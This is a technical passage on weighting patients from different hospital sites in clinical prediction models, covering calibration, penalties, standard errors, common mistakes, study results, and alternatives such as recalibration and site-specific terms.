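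Calibration suffered much more. The table gives four of the models before and after copying. The last column is not from the study. It is the log odds of the outcome's true prevalence, which is what the calibration intercept should become if a model learns from data in which the prevalence is 50%:

| Outcome | Prevalence | AUC, before and after | Calibration intercept, before | Calibration intercept, after | Log odds of prevalence |
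|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undiagnosed diabetes | 4.0% | 0.83, 0.83 | −0.20 | −3.27 | −3.18 |
| Coronary artery disease | 11.1% | 0.76, 0.76 | 0.05 | −2.08 | −2.08 |
| Self-reported diabetes | 13.9% | 0.83, 0.82 | −0.09 | −1.71 | −1.82 |
| Survival after sepsis | 92.6% | 0.70, 0.70 | −0.46 | 2.53 | 2.53 |

The match is close. After copying, patients with a predicted coronary disease risk of 50% had an actual risk of about 11%. The sepsis model has a positive intercept because it predicts survival, the more common outcome, and balancing made it underestimate the chance of survival.

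A simple correction to the baseline would repair most of this damage in these four models, but not in every model. For undiagnosed diabetes, SMOTE cut the calibration slope of an automatically chosen combination of models from 0.98 to 0.17 and its AUC from 0.84 to 0.73. Andersen and colleagues tested only full balancing and did not systematically test how far recalibration could repair the models. One of their data sets adds little, because the model of cardiovascular death had an intercept of −3.30 even without balancing.

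Equal-site weights can cause a milder form of the same problem. They move the baseline only if prevalence differs between sites. In the invented data they moved it by −0.41, compared with −1.6 to −3.1 in the first three rows of the table. Developers still need to check calibration at each site afterwards.

The larger danger is turning on outcome balancing by accident. The "balanced" setting in scikit-learn's logistic regression weights patients by outcome, not by site. According to scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression* documentation, the program multiplies these weights by any sample weights the user supplies. With a prevalence of 11.1%, the setting gives each case a weight of 4.5, so a case with a site weight of 2 ends up with a weight of 9.

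### Combining site weights with sampling weights

Many studies use case-control sampling, in which researchers include all or most patients with the condition and only some of the others. A sampling weight corrects for this by counting each sampled patient as the number of patients they represent in the source population.

Suppose the invented data come from such a study. Campus A saw 18,000 patients in total, 360 of them with the condition, and campus B saw 4,000, 40 with the condition. The researchers included every case, so each case has a sampling weight of 1. The 240 sampled patients without the condition at campus A represent 17,640, so each has a weight of 73.5. The 160 at campus B represent 3,960, so each has a weight of 24.75.

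The real ratio between the campuses is therefore 4.5 to 1, not the 3 to 1 in the sample. To give the campuses equal weight, the researchers should apply the equal-site formula to the real totals and multiply the result by the sampling weights. The site weights are 22,000 / (2 × 18,000) = 0.61 and 22,000 / (2 × 4,000) = 2.75:

| | Sampling weight | Site weight | Combined weight |
|---|---|---|---|
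| A, with condition | 1 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| A, without | 73.5 | 0.61 | 44.9 |
| B, with condition | 1 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| B, without | 24.75 | 2.75 | 68.1 |

Each campus now has a total weight of 11,000, and the prevalence is 2% at campus A and 1% at campus B, as in reality.

Such large weights make the coefficients less precise. If the team only needs a good ranking, it can fit the model with equal-site weights alone and then adjust the baseline at each campus to match the real prevalence. In a case-control sample like that of Feng and colleagues, equal-site weights give the campuses equal shares of the sampled children, not of all the children who visit the two emergency departments.

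### Weights in predictor selection, tuning and testing

A team should first split the data, keeping each site's share and each outcome's share about the same in every part, then calculate the weights from the training part alone. Ionescu and colleagues did both in their simulations. In cross-validation, the team should calculate new weights in every round.

The weights should then enter every step that shapes the model. If developers choose predictors without weights and use weights only to fit the coefficients, the largest site still dominates the choice of predictors. Software can cause this without any warning. scikit-learn's *Metadata Routing* gives the example of a predictor-selection tool that cannot take weights, placed before a regression that can. The documentation also describes an experimental mechanism, off by default, that sends weights to fitting and scoring separately and can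 send different weights to each. When it is on, the program stops with an error if the user supplies weights without stating which steps should use them.

A weighted AUC on pooled validation data can be misleading when choosing between versions of a model. Consider a useless rule that scores every campus A patient above every campus B patient. In the invented data, equal-site weights raise this rule's pooled AUC from 0.65 to 0.71, because pairs of a campus A case and a campus B patient without the condition rise from 36% to 50% of the total weight of all pairs.

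Averaging the AUCs within each site avoids this and also makes selection more sensitive to the small site. In the earlier example, a question raises the AUC by 0.10 within Mission Bay but by only about 0.006 overall. With equal-site weights, it would raise the overall AUC by 0.025 and the average of the two campus AUCs by 0.05.

Software developers disagree on whether to use weights in evaluation at all. The tidymodels packages for the programming language R distinguish frequency weights, which count how often a row of data occurred, from importance weights, which express how much a row should matter. According to tidymodels' *Determine if case weights should be passed on to yardstick*, the packages use only frequency weights when measuring performance. In *case weight blog post discussion*, a thread on a forum for R users, one contributor defends this by arguing that test data should represent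 patients as they occur in practice.

That is a good argument against weighting outcomes in the test data, which would hide poor calibration. The argument is weaker for sites, because a team that wants equal performance at every site needs a score that reflects that goal. But if a developer enters equal-site weights as importance weights, tidymodels will tune the model on unweighted performance. For the final test, the safest choice is to report unweighted results for each site, along with an average that weights sites equally.

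### Keeping the strength of the penalty

Fitting with a penalty on large coefficients, such as the lasso, balances the weighted sum of prediction errors against the size of the coefficients. Doubling all the weights therefore makes the penalty half as strong relative to the errors.

This cannot happen in R's glmnet package, which rescales the weights to add up to the number of patients. In scikit-learn's logistic regression, the sum of the weights does affect the result, and users may not realise that the program applies a penalty by default. The setting C, which is 1 unless changed, is the inverse of the penalty's strength.

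Three sets of weights for the invented data have the same proportions but different sums:

| Weight at campus A | Weight at campus B | Sum of weights | Strength of the penalty relative to the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.667 | 2 | 800 | Unchanged |
| 1 | 3 | 1,200 | One third weaker |
| 1/600 | 1/200 | 2 | 400 times as strong |

The last set is easy to calculate but would shrink every coefficient close to zero. The formula N / (S × n_s) avoids this problem because its weights always add up to N. The team should still choose the penalty again after weighting, because data with an effective sample size of 396 need a stronger penalty than 9,100 equally weighted patients.

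Penalties also depend on the scale of the predictors, so programs often centre and rescale each predictor first. tidyverse's *Using case weights with tidymodels* (2022) recommends centring with a weighted mean when the weights are frequencies, because otherwise the mean of the centred column is not zero. With site weights, either the weighted or the unweighted mean works, as long as the finished model uses the same one for new patients.

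### Copying patients, and standard errors

A team whose software doesn't accept weights can duplicate rows instead. Three copies of every campus B patient and one of every campus A patient make 600 rows for each campus, and a model fitted without a penalty has the same coefficients as with equal-site weights. Randomly discarding 400 campus A patients also balances the campuses, but it leaves 400 patients total, compared with an effective sample size of 600 with the weights.

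If the team copies patients' rows before it splits the data, the same patient can be in both the training data and the test data, and the model will seem to do very well at campus B. Copying also means that the program counts 1,200 patients. Frequency weights also inflate the count, because tidymodels' *case weights* defines them as whole numbers that record how often a row occurred. A weight of 3 therefore means that three such patients existed.

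The false count makes standard errors too small. For the symptom in the example above, whose coefficient is 2.77, the expected standard errors are:

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| No weights, ordinary formula | 0.177 |
| Equal-site weights, ordinary formula | 0.180 |
| Equal-site weights, robust formula | 0.199 |
| Three copies of each campus B patient, ordinary formula | 0.147 |

The ordinary formula treats a patient with a weight of 2 as two independent patients. The robust formula, also called the sandwich estimator, squares each weight when it adds up the random variation, to account for the same patient's variation counting twice. It gives the correct value here, 0.199. After copying, the ordinary formula understates the uncertainty by about a quarter.

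Neither formula accounts for choosing predictors from a large set or for fitting with a penalty. For models built in either way, the team can use the bootstrap. They draw patients at random with replacement, separately at each site, and rerun the whole procedure on that sample, including the weights and the choice of predictors. They repeat this a few hundred times, and the spread of the results indicates the uncertainty.

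### Common mistakes

Most mistakes leave a trace that a developer can look for:

| Mistake | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Inverting the formula, so that large sites get large weights | The sites' total weights differ: 900 and 100 in the invented data |
| Calculating weights before splitting the data | The totals in the training data are not quite equal |
| Passing weights to a program that ignores them | The coefficients match the unweighted model to the last decimal |
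| Using weights that don't add up to N with a penalty | The coefficients change when all weights are ten times as large |
| Leaving outcome balancing switched on | The average predicted risk is near 50% although the condition is rare |
| Tuning on a pooled, weighted AUC | The pooled AUC is well above the AUC within each site |
| Copying patients before splitting the data | Test results at the small site are implausibly good |
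| Entering site weights as frequency weights | The program reports more patients than the study had |
| Giving a handful of patients very large weights | Removing one patient changes the coefficients noticeably |

Fitting an intercept-only logistic regression catches several of these errors. It should return the weighted prevalence, which is 40% in the invented data. A result of 50% means the program ignored the weights or someone used group-by-outcome weights, and 56% means the weight formula is inverted.

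## When equal weighting improves a model and when it does not

Whether equal-site weights help depends mainly on whether one formula can be right for the patients at every site. If it can, weighted and unweighted fits converge to the same coefficients as the sample grows, and the weights only make the estimates less precise. Otherwise, the weights determine which site's errors the fit keeps small.

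### When one formula suits every site

Suppose 30% of the patients with a certain set of findings have the condition. If a model gives them all a risk of 30%, the average penalty is 0.611 per patient. At 40% it is 0.632, and any risk other than 30% gives an average penalty above 0.611. A sample weight multiplies all these penalties by the same number, so it can't give a wrong risk a lower average penalty than the right one. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, proves more generally that if some set of coefficients gives every patient the correct risk, those coefficients have the lowest expected penalty for any mix of patients.

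Hidetoshi Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) covers the case where the mix of findings among training patients differs from that in the population where the model will be used, but patients with the same findings have the same risk in both. If the model has the wrong form, such as a straight line where the true relation is a curve, the best weight in large samples is how common a patient's findings are in the target population divided by how common they are in the training data. If the model has the right form, it is best to weight every patient equally.

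*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) strengthened both halves of this result. When the model has the right form and there are enough patients, no method beats the ordinary unweighted fit by more than a constant factor, and this holds for logistic regression. When the model has the wrong form, in some cases the unweighted fit converges to the wrong coefficients for the target population however much data it gets, while the weighted fit does not. The paper's guarantee for the weighted fit requires an upper limit on the weights, which is another reason to be wary of a site whose patients each count 90 times.

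In another example, the campuses again have 600 and 200 patients, but half of the patients at each now have a certain sign. The risk at both campuses is 80% with the sign and 20% without it. The sign's coefficient is 2.77 with or without weights, so equal-site weights only reduce the effective sample size from 800 to 600.

No real model is exactly right. Ge and colleagues argue that very large models are flexible enough to come close, which makes the unweighted fit the natural default for them. A rule with five yes/no questions is much less flexible, so weights can matter for models like it.

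### One sign that works at only one campus

In a second version of the example, the only change is that the sign has no predictive value at campus B, where the risk is 50% with or without it. Half of the patients at each campus still have the condition, so there is no difference in prevalence like the one that shifted the baseline in the previous section's data.

A single formula can't have a coefficient of 2.77 for one campus and 0 for the other. In the pooled data, 290 of the 400 patients with the sign have the condition (72.5%), as do 110 of the 400 without it (27.5%). The fitted coefficient is the logarithm of the ratio between the two odds, which is 1.94. With equal-site weights, the two risks become simple averages of the campus risks, 65% and 35%, and the coefficient falls to 1.24:

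| | Coefficient | Risk with the sign | Risk without it | Average penalty at A | Average penalty at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted fit | 1.94 | 72.5% | 27.5% | 0.515 | 0.806 |
| Equal-site weights | 1.24 | 65% | 35% | 0.555 | 0.740 |
| Correct risks at A | 2.77 | 80% | 20% | 0.500 | |
| Correct risks at B | 0 | 50% | 50% | | 0.693 |

Without weights, the predicted risks are off by 7.5 percentage points at campus A and 22.5 at campus B, while with weights they are off by 15 points at each. The unweighted fit has the lower average penalty per patient (0.588 against 0.601), but the weighted fit has the lower average of the two campus figures (0.647 against 0.661). More data would not determine which fit is better, because that depends on how much each campus's errors should count.

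Adding the campus as an ordinary predictor would not help here, because the condition is equally common at both campuses and the campus would get a coefficient of 0. The model would need a separate coefficient for the sign at each campus, and then all four risks would be correct with any weights.

The weights do not change the ranking. The weighted and unweighted fits both give patients with the sign a higher risk than patients without it, so both have an AUC of 0.80 at campus A and 0.50 at campus B. The weights clearly improve calibration at B and worsen it at A, but a team that looked only at AUC would conclude that they had failed.

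### When weights change the ranking

The weights change the AUC only if they change how the model ranks patients by predicted risk. They can do this by changing which predictors enter the model or how much the predictors count relative to one another.

Suppose there is a second sign, also present in half of the patients at each campus. At campus A, 65% of patients with this sign and 35% of patients without it have the condition. At campus B, the figures are 85% and 15%. Suppose too that the two signs are independent among patients with the condition and among those without it.

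If the rule can include only one sign, the choice depends on the weights. On the pooled patients, the AUC is 0.725 for the first sign and 0.70 for the second, so an unweighted search picks the first. With equal-site weights, the AUCs are 0.65 and 0.75, so the search picks the second. If the rule can include both signs, the weights change how it ranks patients who have only one of them. The unweighted coefficients are 2.06 for the first sign and 1.83 for the second, so a patient with only the first sign ranks higher. The weighted coefficients are 1.43 and 2.32, so a patient with only the second sign ranks higher.

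| Rule | Weights | AUC at A | AUC at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question | None (first sign) | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| One question | Equal-site (second sign) | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Both questions | None | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Both questions | Equal-site | 0.79 | 0.85 |

The gains at campus B are large, and campus A pays for them. It pays less when the rule has room for both signs.

The rule for children with head injuries, by contrast, improved at Mission Bay in Feng and colleagues' fourth round, and its performance at Oakland did not fall, to two decimal places. This suggests that several sets of questions worked about equally well at Oakland, so the weighted search could find one that also worked at Mission Bay.

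The weighted rule's AUC for the two campuses together was also 0.01 higher, although the unweighted search was designed to raise that measure. The unweighted search may therefore have missed a rule that was at least as good on that measure, and a longer search might have found it without weights. A difference of 0.01 is too small to show whether this happened.

### How different the sites have to be

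When sites differ only slightly, weighting adds more error through lost precision than it removes by reducing bias. The expected squared error of the sign's coefficient is its squared bias plus its squared standard error, and the estimated break-even point is where this sum is the same with and without weights.

In the single-sign example, the coefficient is near 2.77 at campus A and somewhat different at campus B. The pooled coefficient lies about a quarter of the way from A's value to B's, and the weighted one about halfway. The weighted coefficient is more accurate for patients at B only if the two campuses' coefficients differ by more than about 0.18, a factor of 1.2 in the odds ratio. For it to be more accurate when averaged over the two campuses, they must differ by more than about 0.41, a factor of 1.5. With ten times as many patients at each campus, chance matters less, and these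 thresholds fall to about 0.06 and 0.13.

A hospital group with tens of thousands of records can gain from weights even when its sites differ only modestly. A group with a few hundred records should use weights only if its sites differ substantially, and such a difference will be hard to measure because the coefficient at a site with 200 patients is uncertain by several tenths.

### Why weights fade in very flexible models

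The argument so far assumes that the model must make some errors, so fitting it means trading one patient's error against another's. A large neural network can often fit every training example, which removes this trade-off.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, showed this with photographs. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 pictures of each, and gave one animal up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many pictures the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had disappeared for most of the weights they tried. Changing the weights then affected the labels no more than changing the random starting point did: on an average test picture, 82% of the differently weighted networks agreed on the label, compared with 78% of networks that had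 the same weights and different starting points. The effect of weighting also faded in a language model that judged whether two sentences had the same meaning.

Sample weights have little effect once a network gives each training example's actual outcome a probability close to 1, because every penalty is then close to 0 and stays close to 0 even when multiplied by 10 or 100. Byrd and Lipton started from a theoretical result for simpler models. If a straight boundary can separate the two outcomes perfectly, long training moves the boundary towards the position that leaves the widest gap on both sides. That position depends on where the closest examples lie, so counting any of them twice does not change it.

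Two common techniques restored some of the weights' effect. L2 regularisation penalises large coefficients, which stops the network from becoming almost certain about everything and so keeps the errors large enough for the weights to act on. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, also helped, though it was less clear why. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not help. Byrd and Lipton were uneasy about using L2 regularisation even where it worked, because the influence of the weights then depends on the strength of a penalty that developers set for other reasons.

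Later findings are also mixed. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021), a theoretical paper, supports the finding that strong regularisation keeps the weights influential and adds that stopping training early does too. But it cautions that this influence may not improve predictions for new cases, because the weights also change the width of the gap around the decision boundary. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the experiments and found that L2 regularisation restored some of the effect only when the training data were already balanced. L2 regularisation may therefore be of little help when the weights are meant to correct imbalance. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) also reports that how much of the effect returns depends on settings unrelated to the weights.

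These experiments weighted outcomes, not sites, but the mechanism is the same for any sample weight. It seldom affects a short bedside rule. Five yes/no questions allow only 32 combinations of answers, and patients with identical answers will have different outcomes, so some errors always remain. A network that reads whole scans or thousands of words of notes can fit its training data almost perfectly. If its AUC on that data is close to 1, site weights may change little, and a team should compare the weighted and unweighted versions at the small site before reporting a correction.

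A linear model can fit all of its training data if it has enough predictors. In *Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds*, Rao, Monteiro and Mourao-Miranda (2017) predicted the age of healthy people from brain scans taken at two London hospitals, with 210,539 measurements per scan. They built eight training samples of 80 people in which patients from one hospital tended to be older, and tested on people for whom age and hospital were unrelated. Their weights were meant to remove the link between hospital and age, as group-by-outcome weights do for a yes/no outcome, and did not weight the hospitals equally.

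In six of the eight samples, the weighted and unweighted models made identical predictions, and in the other two the weights helped slightly. This may be because the formula multiplies the weights by the estimated amount of random noise in the outcome, so the weights have no effect if the program estimates that noise as zero. This is a guess about the six samples, but such an estimate would not be surprising with over 200,000 measurements for 80 people.

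The paper's other results support the theory more directly. In a simulation, training on an unbalanced sample did no harm when the model had the right form, but made predictions much worse when it had the wrong form. Weighting recovered some of that loss. On the real scans, all the models did better when the researchers trained them on people for whom age and hospital were unrelated, so weighting was a poor substitute for a well-chosen sample.

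### What happened in clinical data

Few studies have tested equal-site weights directly, and the brain-injury rule remains the clearest example. Most other studies that weight patients across hospitals use target-population weights, which make the training patients resemble a chosen population. Their results are only indirect evidence about equal-site weights.

Ren, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders*, studied four Boston hospitals in one health system. The smallest contributed 1,053 stays and the largest 29,845. The share of patients who returned within 30 days ranged from 21% to 43% across the hospitals. They trained a logistic regression and a random forest (a large set of decision trees) at each hospital, using age, sex, race, diagnoses and length of stay, and tested every model at every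 hospital. They drew training samples of equal size so that the large hospitals would not have an advantage, and repeated the whole procedure 100 times.

They measured performance mainly by the F₁-score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flagged patients who have the outcome. It averaged 0.661 when a model was tested at its own hospital and 0.616 when it was tested at another. To close the gap, they used each patient's findings to estimate the probability p that the patient came from the target hospital, and weighted the patient by p / (1 − p). A patient with p = 0.75 counted three times as much as one with p = 0.5. Almost none of the results improved noticeably, and some got worse.

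This type of weighting relies on the assumption that the same findings carry the same risk everywhere, which was not true here. According to the published odds ratios, ten extra days in hospital were associated with 17% lower odds of readmission at Massachusetts General and 14% higher odds at Brigham and Women's. An anxiety diagnosis was associated with 37% lower odds at Massachusetts General and 10% higher odds at McLean. The predictors were also weak, and weights can't supply information that the records lack. At three of the four hospitals, a logistic regression trained on the hospital's own patients did not get above an AUC of 0.6.

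Equal-site weights would probably not have improved a pooled model. Length of stay was the most important predictor in the random forests, but its effect is positive at some of the four hospitals and negative at others. The simple average of the four log odds ratios is about 0.001 per day, so a model that weighted the hospitals equally would have given length of stay almost no effect. Ren and colleagues conclude that each hospital needs its own model.

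Weights helped more in *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which used data from six centres in the United States, Europe and Japan where surgeons had removed liver tumours that had spread from bowel cancer. The models predicted whether the cancer would return within five years. Among patients who had surgery without chemotherapy, the share alive and free of cancer after five years ranged from 22% to 62% across the centres. A model trained at Johns Hopkins, where most cancers returned, predicted risks that were on average within 10 percentage points of the observed ones at two similar centres, but off by nearly 35 points in Graz, where the outlook was much better.

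The team chose weights to make its training patients resemble the general population of such patients, as described by a meta-analysis. It trained a first model at one centre, sorted that centre's patients into eight bands of predicted risk, and compared each band's share of patients with its estimated share in the general population. If a band held 40% of the centre's patients and 20% of the general population, each patient in it got a weight of 0.5. The team then refitted the model with these weights and tested it at the other centres.

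Weighting improved average calibration at the other centres for three of the five training groups treated with surgery alone, and for four of the five groups that also had chemotherapy. The improvement ranged from about 5% to more than 50%, and was largest where the unweighted model was worst. The ranking of patients hardly changed. A test on all the other centres' patients combined favoured the weighted models (p = 0.037), though the ten comparisons behind it are not independent because they reuse the same patients. A second version of the weights, which also matched the patients' findings to the meta-analysis, tended to do less well, perhaps because the published studies described those findings inconsistently.

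As in the one-sign example, the weights changed these real patients' predicted risks but not their ranking. But each model was trained on a single centre, so the weights did not balance sites. Much of the gain may come from moving the average predicted risk towards a more typical value, and a hospital that knows its own recurrence rate could make the same correction by adjusting the model's baseline.

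Weights that favour similar patients did well in a 2022 study of injured children. *Group Probability-Weighted Tree Sums for Interpretable Modeling of Heterogeneous Data* used three PECARN data sets, on brain, neck and abdominal injuries. It weighted each child by the estimated probability of belonging to a particular group and built sets of rules with at most 16 steps. This method had the best overall performance of those tested when the rules had to catch nearly all injuries. It aimed to adapt the rules to a group while still using data from everyone else, rather than to find one compromise for all.

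In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance over patient subpopulations*, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) predicted deaths, long stays and readmissions from hospital records. They compared standard training with methods designed to improve performance for the worst-off subgroup. With few exceptions, no method beat standard training on all the data for every subgroup. They suggest that collecting more data, or more informative data, may be the only way to do better. Their subgroups were not hospital sites, so the study is only indirect evidence that equal weighting of sites may not help.

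The Mayo Clinic study of hospital admissions comes closest to a second test of site balance, although it balanced the sites by discarding patients rather than weighting them. Cutting every emergency department's data to the size of the smallest lowered the AUC at the larger departments without raising it at the smallest. Ryu and colleagues' long model, which included the site as a predictor, could probably already fit the small department. Weighting might have reduced the loss at the larger departments, but there was no gain at the smallest to justify any loss.

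### When to expect a gain

Equal-site weights are most likely to help when a model has few predictors, the team can still change them, and the pooled data come from sites where the same findings matter to different degrees. The brain-injury rule meets all these conditions. If the predictors are fixed, the weights can still improve calibration at a small site, but they will probably change AUC little unless they reverse the relative importance of two strong predictors.

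Three quick fits show whether equal-site weights could improve a model's ranking of patients at a small site. The first uses the pooled data without weights, the second uses the pooled data with equal-site weights, and the third uses only the small site's patients. If the first two rank those patients in nearly the same order, the weights can't help the ranking there. The AUC of the third fit, the refitted AUC, is a rough ceiling. If the pooled model's AUC is already close to it, as the Mayo Clinic model's was at its smallest site, weights have little room to improve the ranking.

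Whether equal weighting helps also depends on the coefficients of the model fitted at each site. When a finding raises the risk at one site and lowers it at another, as length of stay did in Boston, equal weighting produces a compromise that fits neither site. When the sites differ only in how common the condition is, the model needs a separate baseline for each site.

The small site also needs enough patients with the condition to estimate its coefficients reliably, because equal weighting lets chance patterns in its data affect the predictions for every patient at the larger site. The case for weighting is much stronger when the small site has a few hundred cases, the two sites' coefficients visibly differ, and the model is too simple to represent that difference on its own.

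## Other ways to make a model work at every site

Teams apply sample weights while fitting a model, so weights can't help a hospital that has received a finished one. Some gaps between sites also have causes that weights can't correct. The alternatives range from adding the same number to every patient's log odds to building a separate model for each site. Methods that change more of the model usually need data from more local patients.

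### Adjust the risks to local prevalence

When sites differ only in prevalence, a new baseline is enough, and the simplest form of local recalibration supplies it in one line:

log odds of corrected risk = log odds of predicted risk − log odds of training prevalence + log odds of local prevalence

In the invented data, the unweighted pooled model predicts a risk of 80% for patients with the symptom and 20% for the rest. The training prevalence was 50% (log odds 0) and campus B's is 20% (log odds −1.39), so the correction subtracts 1.39 from each campus B patient's log odds. For patients with the symptom, the log odds fall from 1.39 to 0, a risk of 50%. For those without it, they fall from −1.39 to −2.77, a risk of 6%. Both corrected risks are right, and the only local data the hospital needed was its own prevalence.

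A team that used equal-site weights must enter the weighted training prevalence, which is 40% here. If it entered 50%, the corrected risk for a campus B patient with the symptom would be 40% instead of the correct 50%.

The correction moves everyone's log odds by the same amount, so the ranking and the AUC don't change. It is right only if the distribution of findings among sick patients is the same at every site, and the distribution among healthy patients is too.

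Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues (2026) tested the formula in *ARMD-Predict* on models that estimate, before the laboratory result arrives, whether an antibiotic will work against a patient's infection. They left out each of four American academic medical centres in turn, trained five models on the other three, and corrected the predictions with the left-out centre's resistance rate. They measured the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies across ten bands of predicted risk.

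The resistance rate differed from that in the training data by 3 percentage points or more in only five of the 20 combinations of centre and model. The correction reduced the average error in those five by about 40%, from 0.061 to 0.037, and improved four of them. Much of their miscalibration therefore had some cause other than the difference in resistance rate. Across all 20 combinations, the average error fell from 0.044 to 0.033.

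When the team also resampled the data so that 40% of infections were resistant, the correction cut the median error from 0.20 to 0.06. This result makes the formula look better than it should, because resampling left the predictions within the resistant and the susceptible cases unchanged, which guaranteed that the formula's main assumption held. The leave-one-out test also favoured the formula, because it used the left-out centre's actual resistance rate, while a real hospital would have to rely on past figures.

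### Correct the spread of the risks as well

A new baseline doesn't fix predictions that are too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk patients. A hospital can correct these with Platt scaling, which means fitting the regression from the calibration check, actual log odds = a + b × L, to its own patients and using the result as the new prediction.

Recalibration still can't fix how the model ranks patients. In the version of the invented data where a sign predicts the outcome only at campus A, the unweighted model gives campus B patients a risk of 72.5% or 27.5%, but their true risk is 50%. Prevalence is the same at both campuses, so the baseline correction changes nothing. Platt scaling at campus B would fit a slope of 0 and give every patient there a risk of 50%. Those risks would be correct, but the AUC at campus B would still be 0.50.

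Estimating the slope also takes far more data than estimating the baseline. With 900 patients, 90 of whom have the outcome, a hospital can estimate its baseline odds to within a factor of about 1.25. With the same patients and a model whose AUC is 0.63, it could estimate the slope only to within about 0.5.

*Protocol Choices Matter More Than the Aggregation Algorithm* (2026) points out that hospitals can estimate the two numbers together without sharing records, by averaging the steps of the fitting procedure. But the largest hospital's data then mostly determine the correction. *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models* (Brown, Malin and Davis, 2026) reports this in a Tennessee network of one large city hospital and two small, mostly rural ones that uses a model to predict unplanned readmission within 30 days. The city hospital supplied 88%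 to 97% of the pooled data. The joint correction was almost the same as one estimated from the city hospital alone, and it worked less well for the small hospitals.

Each hospital needed about 14,000 to 16,500 patients to recalibrate the model, according to published sample-size guidelines. The city hospital had about 42,300 a year, and the small ones had 3,187 and 905. Corrections fitted to the small hospitals' own data came closer to the ideal on average but varied more.

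### Stretch or borrow data for a small site

Brown and colleagues then tried enlarging the small hospitals' data by copying randomly chosen patients until the count met the guideline. This seemed to help the larger of the two small hospitals but not the smaller. It is hard to see why it should help either, since copies add no information.

In a simulation with the eICU intensive care database, they also used synthetic patients, which are artificial records generated by a program to imitate real ones. They trained a model of death in intensive care on the largest hospitals of a region and recalibrated it for groups of smaller hospitals. The table covers the four groups that had fewer patients than the guidelines recommend. It shows how far the calibration intercept and slope are from their ideal values of 0 and 1, so lower is better. CTGAN and TVAE are two programs that generate synthetic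 records, and both were trained on all the region's hospitals.

| Group | Largest hospitals' data | All hospitals' data | Own data | Own data, copied | Synthetic, CTGAN | Synthetic, TVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northeast 1 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Northeast 2 | 1.07 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| Northeast 3 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 1.14 |
| South 3 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.70 |

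Copying patients made almost no difference. Brown and colleagues conclude that synthetic data from deep learning worked best, but on its own it was never the best choice in these four groups. A mix of synthetic and copied patients did best in Northeast 3, and in the South group the correction from all the hospitals beat every form of augmentation. When the researchers picked individual hospitals at random instead of grouping them, TVAE gave the best result at three of the six smaller hospitals, and local data alone did best at the other three.

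Luo (2022), in *A Roadmap for Boosting Model Generalizability for Predicting Hospital Encounters for Asthma*, proposes that a small site run its patients through models built at other hospitals and use the results as extra predictors in its own model. For a subgroup in which the model predicts poorly, Luo would fit a second model with that subgroup's patients copied several times, and keep the original model for everyone else. Luo gives no results for either proposal.

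### Set the threshold site by site

A hospital that acts on a yes/no alarm can keep the model and change only its threshold. Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022) did this in *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings* with models that screen emergency patients for covid-19 at four groups of English hospitals. They trained a model at each group, set its threshold to catch 85% of cases, and applied it at the other three groups.

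At one hospital group, the imported models caught 67% of cases on average, and resetting their thresholds on local data raised this to 79%. At another, the same change raised it from 71% to 88%. The AUCs, 0.869 and 0.860, did not change. Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on local patients, raised the AUCs to 0.889 and 0.870 but caught about as many cases as the new thresholds did. Many of the missed cases had therefore come from thresholds that didn't suit the local scores. Lowering a threshold also causes more false alarms.

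Changing the threshold can have the same effect as correcting the baseline. Suppose doctors want to act at a true risk of 10%. Campus B's uncorrected risks are 80% and 20%, so a threshold of 10% would flag everyone there, including patients whose true risk is 6%. Either correcting the baseline or raising the threshold on the uncorrected risks to 31% solves this.

Another option is to set each site's threshold separately, aiming for the same sensitivity everywhere. A site with milder cases then needs a lower threshold, so patients with equal risks get different care at different sites, which is a question of fairness as well as statistics. These thresholds are also imprecise at small sites. If a threshold catches 34 of a site's 40 cases, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 94%.

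### Give each site its own terms

A team that still has the pooled data can build the differences between sites into the model:

L = b₀ + u_s + (b₁ + v₁ₛ)x₁ + (b₂ + v₂ₛ)x₂ + …

Here u_s, the site intercept, shifts the baseline at site s, and each v, a site-by-predictor term, changes how much a finding counts at that site. Only the site-by-predictor terms can change how the model ranks patients within a site. In the earlier example with two signs, the unweighted model had AUCs of 0.85 at campus A and 0.68 at campus B, and the model with equal-site weights had AUCs of 0.79 and 0.85. A model with site-by-predictor terms would reach 0.85 at both.

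These terms quickly become numerous. Five predictors at ten sites need 60 coefficients instead of six. Random effects make this manageable by treating the site terms as draws from a common distribution and pulling each one towards the average. The estimate for a site keeps roughly this share of its own difference:

share kept = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

τ is the standard deviation of the true differences between sites, and SE is the standard error of the site's own estimate. If τ is 0.5, a large site with a standard error of 0.1 keeps 96% of its difference, and a small site with a standard error of 0.7 keeps 34%. The small site therefore relies mostly on the others until it has enough patients of its own.

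A new site has no terms yet, so the usual starting point is to set them to zero, which gives the risk at a typical site. If τ for the baseline is 0.5, a predicted risk of 20% could correspond to a risk of about 9% to 40% at a new hospital, so the hospital should correct the prediction for its own prevalence as soon as it can.

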